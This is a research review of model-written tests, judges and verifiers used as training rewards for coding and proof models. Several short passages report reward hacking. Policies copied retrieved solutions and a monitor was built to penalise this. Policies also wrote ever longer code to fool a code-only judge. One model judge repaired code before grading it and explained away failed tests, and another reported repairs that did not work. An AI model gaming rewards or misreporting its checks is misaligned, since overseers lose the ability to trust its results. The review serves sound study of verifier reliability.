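Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write new tests for 11 SWE-bench Verified tasks whose existing tests seemed to accept wrong patches. Each new test was supposed to fail on a particular wrong patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the gold patch (the correct fix), 65 (61.9%) rejected it. Some had simple bugs, such as a wrong import path, and others asserted the opposite of a function's documented behavior.

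A model judge then decided whether each test blocked the wrong patch. Across four versions of the experiment, the judge gave 92 favorable verdicts. Running the tests could settle 61 of these, and 30 of those were wrong because 14 tests failed on the gold patch and 16 let the wrong patch through. In the version that relied on the judge alone, the judge reported successful repairs for 7 of the 8 tasks that really had weak tests, but only one of the repairs worked.

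Eight tasks are a small sample, and Sonnet 4 dates from 2025. Rajan later ran the tests instead of trusting a judge, and for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith's training data, obtained a test that passes on the reference and fails on the wrong fix. Newer models may account for part of the improvement.

A test that catches one known mistake may still misjudge other patches. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SWEPatchTest* on 619 repair tasks, collecting an average of 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches per task from coding agents. Twelve agent configurations then wrote a test suite for each task. A suite counted as fully valid if the old code and every incorrect patch failed it, and the reference patch and every correct patch passed.

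| Test writer | Suites that fail on the old code and pass on the reference | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Fully valid suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

The best rate of fully valid suites, 9.21%, reflects a very strict standard. A suite that judged each patch correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 134 right only about 7% of the time.

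For training, the two middle columns matter more. GPT-5.6 Sol's suites rejected most incorrect patches but also half of the correct ones, so their average J is between 0.39 and 0.50. Fewer of Claude Opus 5's suites were fully valid, but their average J is at least 0.53. Both models' scores are far below Math-Verify's 0.93 on ordinary math problems.

Some of the disagreements may come from flaws in the official tests, which were used to label patches as correct or incorrect. In one task, the official tests checked the order of network addresses, although the issue didn't specify an order. The model-written test didn't check the order, so it accepted a patch labeled incorrect. But it also checked for an error message that neither the issue nor the official tests required, so it rejected a patch labeled correct.

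Training makes models better at writing tests. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen3 model on examples of test writing, chosen for how well the resulting tests separated correct patches from incorrect ones. This roughly tripled the share of the model's test suites that were fully valid and made it better at repairing software.

Contest problems are an easier case, because a correct solution is often available. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, used problems from three contest sites. A model wrote faulty programs that passed some but not all of the existing tests. It then wrote inputs meant to expose the programs' errors, and a correct solution supplied the expected outputs. The team kept a test only if at least one faulty program failed it and a model-written checking program confirmed that the input followed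 the problem's rules.

The checking program rejected about 30% of the tests. The team inspected the remaining tests by hand and found that about 10% were invalid. If invalid tests were spread evenly, about 98.5% of problems would have at least one among the 40 tests used in training. Training worked anyway, so the invalid tests may be concentrated in certain problems. Correct programs may also pass many of them, since two correct programs can give the same output even for an input that the rules forbid.

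| Tests and reward used to train Qwen3-32B | Score on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|
| Existing tests, all must pass | 65.4 |
| New tests without the check on inputs, all must pass | 66.0 |
| New tests, all must pass | 67.8 |
| New tests, with partial credit | 68.4 |

With partial credit, a correct program that fails one invalid test gets a little more reward than a program that fails many tests. This may be enough for GRPO to favor the correct program when no rollout in the group passes every test.

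The existing tests were also largely machine-generated, so this experiment compares two automatic methods rather than models with people.

### Why a human reference usually stays

Even when a model writes the tests, developers usually rely on something people made to judge whether those tests are right. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 sources, gives the example of PyTester, which writes tests from a description without seeing any code, but whose reward during training depended on running the tests on a reference program. A description can also carry over errors from code, so if one model documents a faulty function and another writes tests from that documentation, the tests may require the faulty behavior.

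Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, also used reference programs to train models to write tests. The reward depended mainly on how many small faults, deliberately inserted into the reference program, the tests caught, and partly on the share of tests that the unaltered program passed. On one benchmark, tests from a trained 4-billion-parameter model caught 49.9% of such faults, compared with 30.5% for a model almost seven times its size without this training.

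CURE, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, doesn't need a reference program. It trains one model both to solve programming problems and to write tests for them. But the training problems still come with trusted tests, which determine which of the model's solutions count as correct. The model's own tests then earn rewards for telling the solutions apart:

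- A test that accepts every correct solution earns a point for each wrong solution it rejects.
- A test that rejects any correct solution loses a point for each wrong solution it accepts.

Suppose the model writes 16 solutions, of which 4 are correct. A test that accepts all 4 correct solutions and 3 of the wrong ones earns 9 points. If it rejected one of the correct solutions, it would lose 3 points. Rewarding tests only for accepting correct solutions would encourage tests that accept everything.

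After training, 73% of the tests that a 14-billion-parameter model wrote for coding problems from LiveBench were correct, up from 28%. The team then used a trained 4-billion-parameter model to write all the tests for another model's reinforcement learning. Over 150 steps, the model being trained improved about as much as it did with the trusted tests.

Faulty tests can still be useful if the reward is the number of tests a program passes. Let a be the share of generated tests that are correct, e the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and w the chance that it passes a wrong test. In Wang and colleagues' simplified model, a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one, so its average lead over a wrong program is

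lead per test = a × (1 − e) − (1 − a) × w

For one trained model, e was 36.5% and w was 9.1%. If half of its tests were wrong, a correct program would pass 50% of them and a wrong program about 23%. With enough tests, correct programs would almost always score higher than wrong ones.

This stops working if the model misunderstands a problem the same way when writing the tests and the solutions, because wrong programs would then often pass wrong tests. If w rose to 90%, the lead would be −0.13, and wrong programs would score higher on average.

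#### Letting Python supply the answers

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained models without any collection of problems or answers. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. This gives three kinds of problem whose answers Python can check: predicting the output, finding an input that produces a given output, and writing the program from examples.

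The model also earns a reward for proposing problems of useful difficulty. If it solves a problem in every attempt or in none, the proposal earns nothing. Otherwise, the reward is one minus the success rate, so a problem it solves in a quarter of its attempts earns 0.75.

Two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models gained an average of 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, although they trained only on problems about code. Some Qwen models also improve with random rewards, so checking answers with Python may not explain the whole gain.

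People still wrote the Python interpreter, the three problem types and much of the text the models had first learned from. But nobody had to write an answer key, because running a program determines its output. The same method can't produce an answer key for a question about law or a request to make a website easier to use.

#### Verifiers written by Gemini

Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, had a model write the checkers. They took 6,748 theorems from undergraduate mathematics and removed one condition at a time, which often makes a theorem false. For example, if n is prime, every nonzero number modulo n has a multiplicative inverse. Without the condition that n is prime, this is false, because 2 has no inverse modulo 4.

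For each altered theorem, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a Python program that tests whether a proposed counterexample meets the remaining conditions and violates the conclusion. It produced programs for 12,376 altered theorems, and filtering left 4,707. For about half of those, the program had not confirmed any counterexample.

A team member with graduate-level training in the subject then reviewed 177 of the programs' verdicts on models' answers. The verdicts were right 97.7% of the time; the programs wrongly accepted two answers and wrongly rejected two. This audit covers typical answers, and a stronger policy might find ones that the programs misjudge, though the team found no sign of that in its own training runs.

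Training with these programs as the reward raised Qwen3-4B's success rate on 201 new false statements from 30% to 50%. Imitating counterexamples alone had raised it only to 35%, and that model no longer recognized any true theorem as true when given the usual training prompt. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only violating the conclusion raised recognition of true theorems from 27% before any training to 65%.

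These checkers had less human input than most model-written tests, because no person wrote a reference for each one. They worked partly because the starting theorems were reliable and a program can often test a counterexample by calculation.

### Building and filtering tests in bulk

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a pipeline that combines human-written tests with automation. The pipeline takes pull requests linked to an issue, separates the developers' tests from their fix, and restores the old code. An AI agent then builds the environment and the script that runs the tests, revising the script until the tests fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. People wrote the tests and the fix, but nobody has to assemble each task by hand.

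This check doesn't ensure that the tests match the instruction. Some instructions in the Qwen team's data referred to private Slack discussions, and some tests expected output that contained a typo. The team therefore built another agent to explore each task and judge whether the instruction was clear and whether the tests matched the instruction. On tasks that people had labeled, the agent's best F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 95% for clarity and 81% for the match.

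Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it usually solved. This supports dropping problems on which every attempt fails, as Cheng and colleagues did. An internal Qwen model trained on the filtered tasks scored higher on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro than it did when trained without the filter, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified.

Better tests still can't show whether a policy copied the answer. In the Qwen team's training runs, 4.3% of attempts retrieved material containing the solution, and 72% of those passed, compared with 60% of all attempts. The team added a monitor that examines the commands in each attempt and lowers the reward for suspicious ones. An AI reviewer regularly looked for new tricks and added them to the monitor's list.

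| Average over three versions of SWE-bench | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without suspicious behavior | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with suspicious behavior | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passing attempts | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The ordinary score fell even though honest successes apparently rose. But the evidence for that rise comes from the same monitor, so any trick it missed would count as an honest success.

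The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, and that verifiers must develop along with the models they train. Rajan's attacks support this, since a stronger model got incorrect patches past more of the same tests. But the Qwen team compared its updated monitor with no monitor, so the experiment doesn't show how much the updates added.

The team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves as intended. This rules out a perfect general checker, whether the model being checked is weak or strong. A proof kernel avoids the problem by rejecting anything without a valid proof. A stronger prover may find bugs in the kernel's software, but the rules of logic that the kernel applies still hold.

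### Rubrics and learned graders

When there are no tests to collect, developers can give a model judge a rubric. The Qwen team did this for web pages, with an average of 26 criteria per task covering functions, content, appearance and ease of use.

The judge ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.91, where 1 means identical rankings. But when it compared individual pages, it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Ties may explain part of the low agreement. GRPO compares individual responses, so a judge that ranks models well may still provide a poor reward.

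Policies also learned to exploit judges that saw only the code and screenshots by writing longer and longer code, which raised their scores. The team then built a judge that tests the page in a browser. One model plans clicks and other actions, a program carries them out, and another model grades the recordings and the code. Training with this judge gave higher test scores without the growth in code length.

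Judging a whole software project was harder. When the team used its Qwen-Plus model as the judge, it often read the code without running it, or missed errors that stopped the project from working. Sometimes it repaired the code before grading it or gave reasons to discount failed tests. Better instructions raised the rate at which it picked the best of up to four projects from 57.9% to 67.4%, but adding more rules lowered the rate to 59.6%. The team used each project's original tests to determine which was best.

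*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a learned grader for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. The policy learns to find and correct problems in its own proofs before submitting them. The grader can report flaws that don't exist in a valid proof, so a further check, called meta-verification, assesses whether the reported flaws are real.

Training alternates between the grader and the policy. As the policy's proofs become harder to grade, the system spends more computation on checking them and trains the grader on the resulting labels, so no person has to label the new proofs. But if the grader and the meta-verifier both miss an error, the new labels will miss it too. Lean's kernel doesn't have this weakness, but it accepts only formal proofs.

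### A limit or a starting anchor?

The argument that human authorship limits training is strongest where correctness depends on what someone wanted. The Qwen team notes that people often can't state all their expectations until they see a result that violates one. A model that writes tests from an incomplete request has to guess the missing expectations, and the results on SWEPatchTest show how often its guesses differ from the official tests.

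People also write faulty checkers, as OpenAI's audits and Zhu and Kang's corrections to database problems showed. On MBPP, Zhang found no measurable difference between training on the original tests and training on automatically generated ones.

These results suggest that who writes a checker matters less than whether independent evidence can expose its mistakes. Rajan's model-written tests were unreliable when another model judged them, but running them on the gold patch identified many of the bad ones. One human-written reference solution can therefore help screen any number of model-written tests. On this view, human work is the starting point, and models can extend it furthest where running a program or checking a proof settles the answer.

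Feedback from users could also guide training on tasks that nobody can fully specify in advance. The Qwen team collected software engineers' replies to a coding assistant and had a language model label them as approval, rejection or neither. Of the replies after the opening request, 20% were labeled rejection and only 3.5% approval. Training a model on this feedback, with a method that learns from preferences instead of a checker, raised its score on an internal software benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%.

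CURE provides the most direct evidence that a model can take over writing tests after learning from human ones. However, the run that relied entirely on model-written tests lasted only 150 steps, which may be too short to reveal a late failure. Huang, Zeng and colleagues' fine-tuned math judge failed only after about 450 steps.
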